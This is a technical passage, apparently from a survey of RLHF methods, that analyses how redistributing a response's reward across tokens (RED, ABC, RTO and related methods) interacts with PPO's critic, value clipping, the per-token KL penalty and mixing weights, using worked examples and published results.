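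These starting values affect how to read RED's results. Li and colleagues ran their experiments with the Safe-RLHF code, and their algorithm listing includes an initial critic as an input but not its source. If both methods started with a critic near zero, only RED had the prefix scores from the first batch. Copying the reward model into the critic would then have given the sparse reward the same start. If both methods started with a copy, the sparse reward already had that advantage, RED started with doubled predictions, and something else must explain RED's higher scores. A fair comparison would give each reward the starting critic that suits it.

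### Two value-loss curves

Chan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to give helpful answers in a dialogue task, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and plotted the critic's loss, usually called the value loss. It was far lower with ABC than with the sparse reward. They argue that token rewards lower the variance of the lambda-return, the critic's target. By their account, the critic then converges faster and becomes more accurate, which makes the policy's gradient estimates better and less biased.

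Koo and colleagues found a similar drop in value loss when they used SHAP and LIME to redistribute 80 percent of the score and left the rest at the last token. They conclude that the critic approximates the long-term returns well, which makes the policy's updates more stable. They used the same base model, reward model and dataset as Chan and colleagues, so the two curves are not very independent evidence.

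The critic's target at token $t$ is $A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, so before its first update on a batch, its error against that target is exactly $A_t$. The value loss at that point is the average squared advantage (some implementations halve it). Anything that makes the advantages smaller lowers this loss, so a lower value loss does not by itself show that the critic is more accurate.

With equal shares and a fixed length, the return-to-go is the score times the fraction of tokens left, and the average square of that fraction is

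$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{T-t+1}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{(T+1)(2T+1)}{6T^2} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

The mean squared target therefore falls to about a third. Lambda changes the comparison further. Take a 200-token response with a score of 6 and an untrained critic that predicts zero everywhere. The value losses are:

| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 36 | 1.85 |
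| Equal shares | 12.1 | 0.31 |

The critic is the same in all four cases and has learned nothing, yet its loss ranges from 36 to 0.31. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the sparse reward's loss is low because the targets for early tokens consist mostly of the critic's own predictions, which are consistent with each other but all wrong. Dividing the reward equally among the tokens reduces this loss by another factor of six.

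The difference remains after training. Suppose the critic has learned the average score exactly, but nothing in the text reveals whether a particular response will score above or below it. The remaining loss is three times lower with equal shares at $\lambda = 1$, and six times lower at $\lambda = 0.95$. If the text reveals the score gradually, the gap at $\lambda = 1$ is smaller, because most of the uncertainty is at early tokens, where equal shares reduce the target least.

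Attention and SHAP shares are not equal, so these exact factors don't apply to the published curves. A split that gives much of the score to the final token behaves more like the sparse reward. Koo and colleagues also left part of the score at the last token, which weakens the effect. If their shares were close to equal, the mean squared target at $\lambda = 1$ would fall to 41 percent instead of 33.

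Chan and colleagues may still be right that the critic learned faster, because token rewards with $\lambda < 1$ shorten the delay before the score reaches the targets of early tokens. But a value-loss curve can't distinguish faster learning from smaller targets. The paper's statement about variance is correct for the absolute size of the noise, but at $\lambda = 1$ with equal shares and a fixed length, the signal shrinks by the same factor, so it is no easier for the critic to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

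### Explained variance is a fairer measure

A fairer measure compares the critic's errors with the variation in the returns it has to predict. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts every return perfectly, apart from any constant offset. A constant prediction gives 0, and a negative value means the critic is worse than a constant. Multiplying the returns and the predictions by the same number doesn't change the explained variance, so unlike the value loss, it doesn't improve just because the targets are smaller.

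Pan and colleagues show how this relates to PPO's noise when lambda is 1 and the only reward arrives at the end. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values across states, $E$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $N$ the average variance of the returns from a single state. Then

$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}.$$

The explained variance is positive when the critic makes the advantages less noisy than subtracting the batch's average return would. If the outcomes are partly random, it is below 1 even for an exact critic, with $E = 0$.

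Explained variance can still mislead when the rewards differ. With equal shares, the return-to-go falls steadily through every response, so a critic can explain much of the variation just by knowing the token's position. Suppose scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and responses are long and of equal length. A critic that multiplies 6 by the fraction of tokens left has an explained variance of

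$$\frac{6^2}{6^2 + 4 \times 2^2} \approx 0.69$$

over all tokens, although it can't tell one response from another. With the sparse reward, the equivalent critic predicts 6 everywhere and has an explained variance of 0. Computing the measure separately at each position removes this problem.

Prefix differences cause the opposite error. If the prefix score is a perfect forecast, the critic has only noise left to explain. The best critic then predicts zero and has an explained variance of 0, even though $V + \Phi$ is as good as any critic could be. Researchers should therefore compare $V + \Phi$ with the final score. They should also report the average error, because being 3 points too high everywhere does not change a critic's explained variance.

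The explained variance reported for critics leaves room for improvement. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, measured it on held-out responses every 50 PPO steps. After a warm-up phase that trained only the critic, it was 0.52 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.48 for a 3-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.79 and 0.76. The paper's method credits each segment of a response with the change in the critic's prediction, which amounts to a prefix difference that uses a trained critic instead of the reward model.

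### Value clipping can hold back a critic with large targets

Many PPO programs also limit how far the critic's prediction can move on each batch. If $Y_t$ is the critic's target, the usual loss is

$$\max\Bigl[(V(s_t) - Y_t)^2,\ \bigl(\text{clip}(V(s_t),\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \epsilon_V,\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \epsilon_V) - Y_t\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 5.4 and $\epsilon_V$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction rises above 0.2, the clipped prediction stays at 0.2 and has the larger error, so the loss, which takes the maximum of the two errors, equals the clipped one. This error doesn't depend on the critic's parameters, so the gradient is zero and this token has no further effect on the critic until the next batch.

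Chan and colleagues set this limit to 0.2 in all three of their tasks and turned off score scaling and normalization. Their average scores during training ranged from 5.8 to 9.2, depending on the task and method. Scores in the dialogue task were high from the start. Koo and colleagues measured an average of 5.40 on test prompts for the same model before reinforcement learning. A critic that starts near zero and moves by 0.2 per batch takes 27 batches to reach 5.40, or 432 responses at the batch size of 16.

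Clipping restricts the critic's updates more under the sparse reward than under a split reward. With a critic that predicts zero everywhere and $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token's target under the sparse reward is the full 5.4, so clipping removes about 96 percent of the change needed to reach it. When the reward is split equally across a 200-token response, no target is above 0.54, and clipping removes at most 63 percent. The critic would still have to reach 5.4 at the first token, where the expected return is the same under both rewards, but at later tokens it would have to reach only about half that on average.

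This is an inference from the published settings. Neither paper tested value clipping, and shared parameters or optimizer momentum can move a prediction past the limit. If the effect is real, it would keep the value loss high early in training with the sparse reward and explain part of the gap between the curves. Rerunning the sparse-reward experiment without value clipping would be an easy test.

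Large targets may also have disturbed the policy directly. Both papers used the TRL library and refer to the critic as a value head, which in TRL's PPO at the time was an extra output on the policy network. In that setup, the value loss changes layers that the policy also uses. Chan and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1 and did not limit the size of the gradient. When layers are shared, smaller targets could make training more stable even if the critic's predictions were no more accurate, but this benefit would not apply with a separate critic network.

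### Would better critics make redistribution unnecessary?

Prefix differences help only while the critic is imperfect, so anything that improves the critic should reduce their benefit. Several recent papers improve the critic without changing the reward.

One approach is to train the critic before the policy starts to change. Pan and colleagues trained language models with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that the critic was less accurate than a constant prediction for about the first 150 steps. Meanwhile, the policy's gradients were unusually large and its success rate was low and unstable. Learning was faster and steadier when they trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand, or when they replaced its predictions with the batch's average return for the first 50 steps. On another puzzle, FrozenLake, they added random noise to a fully trained critic, and performance fell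 steadily as the noise grew. This is good evidence that the critic's errors hurt performance.

EVPO uses the critic only when its explained variance on the current batch is positive, and otherwise subtracts the average return. Compared with PPO, it raised the success rate from 31.4 to 60.4 percent on Sokoban and from 37.3 to 41.6 percent on mathematics problems. All these tasks give a single reward at the end, so a large part of PPO's shortfall with a sparse reward can come from relying on a bad critic too early.

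Pretraining the critic removes the early errors that give prefix differences their head start, but it requires extra responses. Wei and colleagues pretrained the critic for their computer-terminal tasks with 250 updates of 64 attempts each, or 16,000 attempts in total. Their PPO runs then used between 25,600 and 409,600 attempts to train the policy. Prefix scores need only the reward model's existing pass over each response, so they are most attractive when generating responses takes a lot of compute and the training run is short. If a developer combines the two methods, pretraining the critic on the redistributed returns keeps its initial predictions from being too high by $\Phi$.

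A pretrained critic can also get worse as the policy changes. *Start Classifying* (2026) compares two ways of training pretrained critics on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The standard critic outputs one number and is trained with squared error. A categorical critic instead divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its training target spreads the probability over the bins near the observed return. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as $V$ and is otherwise unchanged.

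The standard critic overestimated the value of responses that were likely to fail. For unfinished responses with a true success rate below one half, its mean squared error was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for the categorical critic. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard critic gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones 0.23, so PPO discouraged failures far more strongly than it encouraged successes. With the categorical critic, the averages were about −0.46 and 0.46. The standard critic's imbalance grew during training, despite the pretraining.

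For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the categorical critic raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 15.9 to 18.7 percent. The experiments used lambda = 1, so the gain must come from less noise or from effects on the later gradient steps of each batch. Prefix differences at lambda = 1 can help only in the same two ways, so a developer who already has a good categorical critic should expect less from them.

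Categorical critics need a fixed range of values, which is easy to choose when every return lies between 0 and 1. Reward-model scores have no natural limits, and prefix differences make the range harder to choose because $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] - \Phi(s_t)$ can be negative even if all the final scores are positive. *Start Classifying* notes that the best range and amount of smoothing can depend on the task's rewards.

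None of these papers tested token rewards together with a better critic. Most of their tasks used right-or-wrong rewards, so no reward model was available to score unfinished text. A direct test would be to train a weak and a strong critic, each once with the sparse reward and once with prefix differences. If the argument here is right, prefix differences would help the weak critic much more than the strong one.

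As critics improve, attention shares, equal shares and Shapley values lose their advantage of lower noise but keep their bias.

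## How token rewards combine with the per-token KL penalty

Redistribution splits the response score across the tokens and leaves the per-token KL penalty unchanged. At lambda = 1, the trade-off between total score and total KL divergence stays the same, but the balance at individual tokens can change a lot, because a token's penalty can be larger than its share of the score.

### The combined reward

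Each token's final reward is its redistributed reward minus its own KL penalty, $r_t = c_t - \beta k_t$. The penalty is already computed per token, so it does not need to be redistributed, and it does not add to the bias of attention shares and Shapley values.

The penalty has to use the log-ratio of the sampled token. Both Li and colleagues and Chan and colleagues write it as the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. That divergence is the same whichever token the policy draws, so although it looks like a less noisy version of the log-ratio, in the reward it would act as a baseline for that token. It would not pull the probabilities at that position back towards the reference model. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5 each. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, so the penalty lowers the reward for the first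 token and raises it for the second, which pulls the policy back. The KL divergence is 0.37 whichever token is drawn, so it would lower the reward equally for both. RED's pseudocode correctly uses the sampled log-ratio.

GAE and the critic's targets use both the token rewards and the penalties. When gamma and lambda are both 1, the first token's return-to-go is $R - \beta \sum_t k_t$ regardless of how the score is split (RED also subtracts the prompt's score). Even with a perfect prefix score, the critic must still learn to predict the future penalties, which grow as the policy moves away from the reference model.

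Below lambda = 1, the split affects how much of the score reaches early tokens directly, while the KL penalty reaches them either way. Take a 200-token response with a score of 2, $\beta = 0.02$ and a log-ratio of 0.1 at every token. The total penalty is 0.4, a fifth of the score. The direct contributions to the first token's advantage are:

| | Score | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Either reward, $\lambda = 1$ | 2 | 0.4 |
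| Sparse reward, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.00007 | 0.04 |
| Equal shares, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Equal shares restore the ratio of five to one, because both terms are spread evenly and lose the same fraction. With the sparse reward, the first token's direct signal is almost all penalty, and the score has to reach that token through the critic. This imbalance is absent in the first batch, when the policy still matches the reference model, because the penalties grow only as the policy changes. If the critic is still inaccurate by then, PPO mostly pulls early tokens back towards the reference model.

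### When the penalty outweighs the token reward

If a good response scores 1 point more than an average one and that point is split equally over 500 tokens, each token gets 0.002. With $\beta = 0.02$, which Li and colleagues used for two of their three tasks, a token with a log-ratio of 0.1 has a KL penalty of the same size.

The two terms add up differently, however. The shares all have the same sign, whereas log-ratios are positive for some tokens and negative for others. When two distributions are close, the average log-ratio is about half its variance. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average is therefore only about 0.005, and the expected penalty for the whole response is $0.02 \times 500 \times 0.005 = 0.05$, a twentieth of the point at stake. The random parts of different tokens' log-ratios are uncorrelated, so their sum grows only with the square root of the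 number of tokens. For the first token, this gives:

| Lambda | Part of the point that arrives directly | Standard deviation of the summed penalties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0064 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 22 |

At $\lambda = 1$, noise from the KL penalty is harmless here. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it is noticeable but still smaller than the signal. It would hide the token reward only if $\lambda$ were close to zero, $\beta$ were much larger, or the policy had moved much further from the reference model. A single unusual token can also matter, since a log-ratio of 5 gives a penalty of 0.1, which is 50 times one token's share of the reward.

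This affects prefix differences less, because a reward model's score can change sharply at a decisive token. A rise of 0.5 outweighs the penalty on any log-ratio below 25.

Summing does not help at the end of a response, where few rewards remain to be added. Suppose the policy is choosing the last of 500 tokens, the reference model gives two options equal probability, and one option raises the score by 1. With the sparse reward or prefix differences, the reward for the better option is higher by 1. If the KL coefficient is 0.02, PPO settles at log-odds of $1/0.02 = 50$, so the policy almost always picks that option. With equal shares, the reward is higher by only 0.002. The log-odds settle at $0.002/0.02 = 0.1$, and the policy picks the better option 52.5 percent of the time.

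This is a lasting error, which neither a better critic nor a larger batch removes. For responses of a fixed length $T$ and lambda = 1, equal shares have the same effect on token $t$ as raising the KL coefficient to

$$\beta\,\frac{T}{T-t+1}.$$

The coefficient reaches twice its starting value halfway through the response, ten times at token 451 of 500, and 500 times at the last token. Giving each token an equal share of the reward still ranks all options correctly when the response length is fixed, but the KL penalty now keeps the policy too close to the reference model on late tokens, so it doesn't move far enough towards the better options.

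### RED's formula for the best policy

In their appendix, Li and colleagues take the formula for the best policy over whole responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R/\beta)$ up to rescaling, and apply it to single tokens:

$$\pi(y_t \mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c_t}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula raises the probability of tokens with a high immediate reward and ignores the rewards that follow them.

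The correct formula includes the value of the text that follows. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, derive a version equivalent to

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most that any policy can earn from state $s$ onwards, counting both rewards and KL penalties.

An example shows how much the two formulas can differ. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B equal probability. Each is followed by one forced token.

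| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this token | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the next token | −1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability from the immediate reward | 73% | 27% |
| Probability under the best policy | 38% | 62% |

The immediate formula produces a policy that favors A, although B has the higher total. After the KL penalty, this policy earns 0.02 on average, compared with 0.28 for the best policy and 0.25 for the unchanged reference model.

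For prefix differences, the immediate formula is exact if every prefix score equals

$$\Phi(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s\right].$$

In that case, the prefix score already includes everything the rest of the response can add. This score is close to the average score of the reference model's continuations when $\beta$ is large, and approaches the score of the best continuation when $\beta$ is small. A reward model trained only on finished responses won't necessarily produce either value for unfinished text.

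Li and colleagues use their formula to connect RED with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They write $Z_t$ as a function of the prompt alone, so they cancel it when comparing two responses to the same prompt. But $Z_t$ sums over the possible next tokens, so it depends on all the text before them. In the example, it is 0.37 after A and 1.65 after B, so it does not cancel. Their conclusion that RED and DPO have the same best policy still follows from the formula for whole responses.

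PPO never uses the per-token formula, so the mistake does not affect RED's training. PPO would move towards that formula only if lambda were 0 and the critic always predicted zero. The advantage would then be $c_t - \beta k_t$, and the policy would receive no information about later rewards.

### Token rewards from a DPO model

The correct formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = c_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

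so the best policy's log-ratio is a token reward that already includes the value of what follows. Over a whole response, the values cancel except for the one at the prompt, and the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus $V^*(s_1)$. Zhong and colleagues build a method on this, called Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a policy with DPO, and then use its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO.

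Let $d_t = \log \pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and let $\eta$ be the weight on this reward. RTO's full reward is

$$r_t = \eta d_t - \beta k_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = \eta d_T - \beta k_T + R.$$

The paper also allows a coefficient on $R$, which is 1 in the main experiments. The response score comes from a separate reward model, and Zhong and colleagues say it helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

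RTO's token reward and its KL penalty are both log-ratios against the same reference model, so they can partly cancel. If $\eta = \beta$, the reference model drops out:

$$\beta d_t - \beta k_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The remainder is an ordinary KL penalty for leaving the DPO policy, so without $R$ the best PPO could do is reproduce that policy. Adding $R$ gives standard RLHF with the DPO policy as the reference model.

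In the main experiments, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.01. The reward before the last token is then

$$0.04\,d_t - 0.01 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

which pays extra for tokens that DPO made more likely. Leaving $R$ aside, the best policy multiplies every DPO log-ratio for a whole response by $0.05/0.01 = 5$. If DPO doubled the odds of one response over another, RTO's target would raise them by a factor of $2^5 = 32$.

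RTO is therefore not a redistribution in the strict sense. It adds a new reward to $R$, and the best policy changes. But one of the paper's ablations subtracts the summed DPO rewards at the last token, so that the total is $R$ again. This version is a prefix-difference redistribution with

$$\Phi(s_t) = \eta \sum_{j<t} d_j,$$

a potential that depends only on the text so far. It matches RED in form, with a DPO model in place of the reward model's scores for unfinished text. At lambda = 1, it would have the same expected gradient as the sparse reward.

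Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with lambda at 0.95 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges its answers against a baseline model's. The table gives win rates in percent, with and without the benchmarks' corrections for length or style.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, style-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
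| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| PPO, sparse reward | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| RTO, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| RTO, paid at the last token | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RTO, total reduced to $R$ | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

The clearest comparison is between RTO and the version that gives all its rewards at the last token, since only the timing differs. Rewarding each token separately raised all four results by 6 to 9 points. The version with its total reduced to $R$ did almost as well as full RTO, so most of the benefit seems to come from the timing of the rewards and little from the change in their total. These results are good evidence that prefix differences can help PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$.

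The comparison with ordinary PPO is harder to interpret because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, RTO used one with 1 billion, and the policy's learning rate also differed. RTO matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data, but it had also learned from preference pairs through DPO. The benchmark tables give no KL divergences, so they don't show whether RTO moved further from the reference model.

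A smaller experiment on summarizing Reddit posts supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 judged RTO's summaries better than DPO's in 61 percent of comparisons and better than PPO's in 67 percent. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The KL coefficient was 0.05 for RTO and 0.03 for PPO.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can make it much easier to find the best response. In their example, a response has three tokens with two options each, and the token rewards are the log-probabilities of an ideal policy that gives the best response a probability of at least one half. A learner given only total scores may have to try all eight responses, but token rewards reduce this to at most four, because once a token is unlikely enough, the learner can rule out every response that continues from it. This search requires exact token rewards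 and a procedure that discards every continuation of a rejected token, so it explains little about PPO, which only adjusts probabilities after each batch.

### The KL penalty in the loss

ABC, RED and RTO all subtract the KL penalty from the reward. The main alternative, which GRPO made popular, adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the policy's loss. The penalty then bypasses GAE and the critic, and redistribution has no effect on it.

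The two placements also give different gradients. With $g_t$ again standing for token $t$'s log-probability gradient, the gradient of the expected KL divergence over a response is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t k_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \Bigl(\sum_{j \ge t} k_j\Bigr) g_t\Bigr].$$

Each token's weight includes its own log-ratio and all the later ones. If a token switches the response into a language where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly, it should be penalized for that later disagreement. PPO does exactly this when the penalty is in the reward and lambda = 1. A penalty in the loss normally treats the sampled text as fixed, so it leaves out the token's effect on later log-ratios, as notes on *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explain. With lambda below 1 and an untrained critic, a penalty in the reward only partly accounts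 for that effect, because GAE gives later log-ratios less weight.

The formula used to estimate the KL divergence also affects the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the log-ratio $k$ with another common estimate, $e^{-k} - 1 + k$, which is never negative. Each can be placed in the reward or in the loss. Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average, but three of the four combinations give a biased gradient.

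| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | Unbiased gradient, stable training | Gradient averages to zero, training often unstable |
| $e^{-k} - 1 + k$ | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

The log-ratio fails in the loss because its gradient is $g_t$, which averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. The other estimate works better there because, on average, it minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, separately at each token.

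Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared the two stable combinations. For Qwen with $\beta = 0.05$, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave scores 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. These results support keeping the log-ratio in the reward. However, the experiments used right-or-wrong rewards and no critic, so they don't test what happens when the log-ratio passes through GAE.

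A third estimate makes the loss behave more like the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, connect the two placements, and a summary of the paper reports Liu and colleagues' proof that half the squared log-ratio in the loss has the same gradient as the log-ratio in the reward. The calculation takes one line:

$$\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}k_t^2 = k_t \nabla k_t = k_t\,g_t.$$

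In PPO, this matches only the penalty's effect on its own token. It omits the effect on earlier tokens, which GAE adds when the penalty is in the reward.

The placements also differ when PPO takes several gradient steps per batch. A penalty in the reward stays fixed during those steps. It is part of the advantage, so PPO multiplies it by the probability ratio $\rho_t$ and may clip it. A penalty in the loss changes with the policy at every step and still acts on tokens where clipping has switched off the reward's gradient. But it needs a correction because an older policy generated the text. For the token-level divergence, this means multiplying each estimate by $\rho_t$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights make the gradient exact in this case. Slides for the paper describe GRPO's gradient as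 a biased estimate of the intended one.

For redistribution, whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss matters most when a program divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Suppose prefix differences cut this standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 without changing the expected gradient. Normalization then makes the score's part of the gradient four times larger than it would be with the sparse reward. If the KL penalty is in the loss, normalization does not scale it, so its strength relative to the score falls to a quarter and the policy moves further from the reference model with the same $\beta$. If the penalty is in the reward, normalization scales both terms equally.

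This problem can affect one term in RED, a loss on examples from supervised training. Li and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward, but they also add this loss, which helps keep the policy close to its starting behaviour. They gave this loss a weight of 8 in all the runs with the original LLaMA model. Any method that changes the size of the advantages can also change the loss's relative strength.

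### Comparing scores at equal KL

A policy can usually raise its score by moving further from the reference model. If training with redistributed rewards reaches a higher score than training with the sparse reward after the same number of steps, the policy may have gained more score at the same distance from the reference model, or it may have moved further. In the second case, training with the sparse reward could reach the same score with more steps, a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$. Comparing scores at the same KL divergence from the reference model distinguishes these two cases.

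A policy that moves further from the reference model can also get worse in ways the score does not measure. According to Lambert, a policy that fits the reward model too closely may repeat text, switch languages or produce nonsense. A method that optimizes the score faster can reach this point sooner.

Chan and colleagues plotted the score against the KL divergence during training. At almost every level of KL divergence, training with ABC scored higher than training with the sparse reward. In the sparse-reward run, the KL divergence also rose too far and then fell back, which made the curve hook-shaped. Chan and colleagues point out that a program set to stop at a certain KL divergence could end such a run too early.

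Noise is a plausible explanation, because random errors in the updates move the policy away from the reference model without raising the score. A method with less noise should therefore reach a given score at a lower KL divergence. This could happen even if both methods would eventually arrive at the same policy, so the plot supports the claim that ABC learns more efficiently but gives little evidence about whether ABC's bias would matter after longer training.

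All the methods in this experiment used an adaptive KL coefficient. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that RLHF programs often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Chan and colleagues started at $\beta = 0.2$ with a target of 6 for every method and task. At those values, the penalty for a whole response is 1.2 points. Adapting $\beta$ helps bring the methods to a similar KL divergence, but their objectives differ during training whenever their coefficients do. A method that moves away from the reference model quickly will have a higher $\beta$ for a while and will score lower than it would have with a fixed coefficient.

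The RED paper lists one KL coefficient for each task, 0.02 for question answering and summarization and 0.1 for the safety task. On Nectar, RED's KL divergence rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, which Li and colleagues attribute to large early policy updates. Among the methods they compared, those with higher scores generally had higher KL divergence. Part of RED's lead in score therefore reflects its greater distance from the reference model, but the reported averages do not show how much.

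RED still looks better on the objective that PPO was maximizing. With the original LLaMA model, it scored about 2 points higher on Nectar than the sparse reward did. At $\beta = 0.02$, its KL divergence would have to be about 100 higher to cancel that lead. But with such a small coefficient, the objective mostly measures the score, so a policy that exploited errors in the reward model would also do well on it.

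A fairer test would train models with each method at several values of $\beta$, score them with both the reward model and an independent judge, and plot the final scores against the final KL divergences. It should also report response lengths, because log-ratios add up over tokens. A model that writes longer responses can have a higher total KL divergence even if its average KL divergence per token is no higher.

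## Mixing with the terminal score, normalizing and clipping

Developers often redistribute only part of the response score and leave the rest at the last token. PPO implementations may also center, rescale or clip the scores, rewards or advantages. These steps mostly change the size of the updates when the reward is sparse, but with token rewards they can change which response PPO favors, depending on where in the calculation they occur.

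### Two ways to combine the rewards

With mixing weight $w$, the reward is

$$r_t = w\,c_t - \beta k_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = w\,c_T + (1-w)R - \beta k_T.$$

The mixture is the sparse reward at $w = 0$ and full redistribution at $w = 1$. If the redistributed token rewards sum to $R$, so does the mixture, for any $w$. With RED, they sum to $R - \Phi(s_1)$, where $\Phi(s_1)$ is the prompt's score, so the mixture sums to $R - w\,\Phi(s_1)$.

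The ABC paper's first formula counts the score twice, so the total is $2R$. Maximizing $2R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives the same policy as maximizing $R$ minus $\beta/2$ times the divergence. The formula therefore halves the KL penalty's strength relative to the score, although an adaptive KL coefficient would partly offset this. The paper's second formula is the mixture above. Chan and colleagues warn that their optimality proof does not cover $w = 1$, because the proof treats the token rewards as an addition to a positive multiple of the original reward. The warning is unnecessary, since the total is still $R$ at $w = 1$.

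### What the weight does to prefix differences

For prefix differences, the last token's reward before the KL penalty is

$$w\,[R - \Phi(s_T)] + (1-w)R = R - w\,\Phi(s_T),$$

and every earlier token receives $w\,[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)]$. By the same argument as before, PPO computes the advantages it would compute with the sparse reward and the critic $V + w\Phi$. The mixing weight thus sets how much of the prefix score PPO adds to the critic. At lambda = 1, the expected gradient is the same for every $w$.

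The best weight depends on what the critic already predicts. For the four-token example, the mean squared errors of $V + w\Phi$ against the average final scores are:

| Starting critic | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.15 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Copy of the reward model | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.62 |

A critic that starts at zero benefits from the full prefix score, while one copied from the reward model does best with almost none of it. The best weight also depends on how well prefix scores predict final scores. If the two have the same mean and variance, the weight that best predicts the final score equals their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, half the prefix score predicts the final score better than the full prefix score does, because the full score adds too much error.

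Mixing gives little protection against misleading prefix scores when lambda is low. In the earlier example with two openings, the better one had a final score 0.2 higher but a prefix score 0.4 lower. With a zero critic, $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens still to come, PPO favors the better opening only if $w$ is below 0.003. The part of the score left at the last token has almost no effect on the opening's advantage, so even a small weight on the prefix scores makes PPO favor the worse opening.

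### What the weight does to finished-response splits

Let $q_t$ be the share of the score that a full redistribution would have paid before token $t$. Without the KL penalty, the return-to-go of a finished-response split is

$$G_t = R - w P_t = R\,(1 - w\,q_t).$$

At lambda = 1, the error in the expected gradient is proportional to $w$, because it comes from PPO omitting the earlier rewards $P_t$. In the earlier two-token example, response A scored 1 and left 10% of its score for the second token, while B scored 0.8 and left 80%. The second token's return-to-go is $1 - 0.9w$ for A and $0.8 - 0.16w$ for B.

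| Mixing weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

PPO prefers the better response only if $w$ is below $0.2/0.74$, or about 0.27. In general, it ranks two options correctly when $w$ times the difference in their earlier rewards is smaller than the difference in their scores. The same calculation for the other examples gives these limits:

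| Choice | Difference in score | Difference in earlier rewards | Largest safe $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, uneven shares | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Stop at token 10 or continue to 20, equal shares | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
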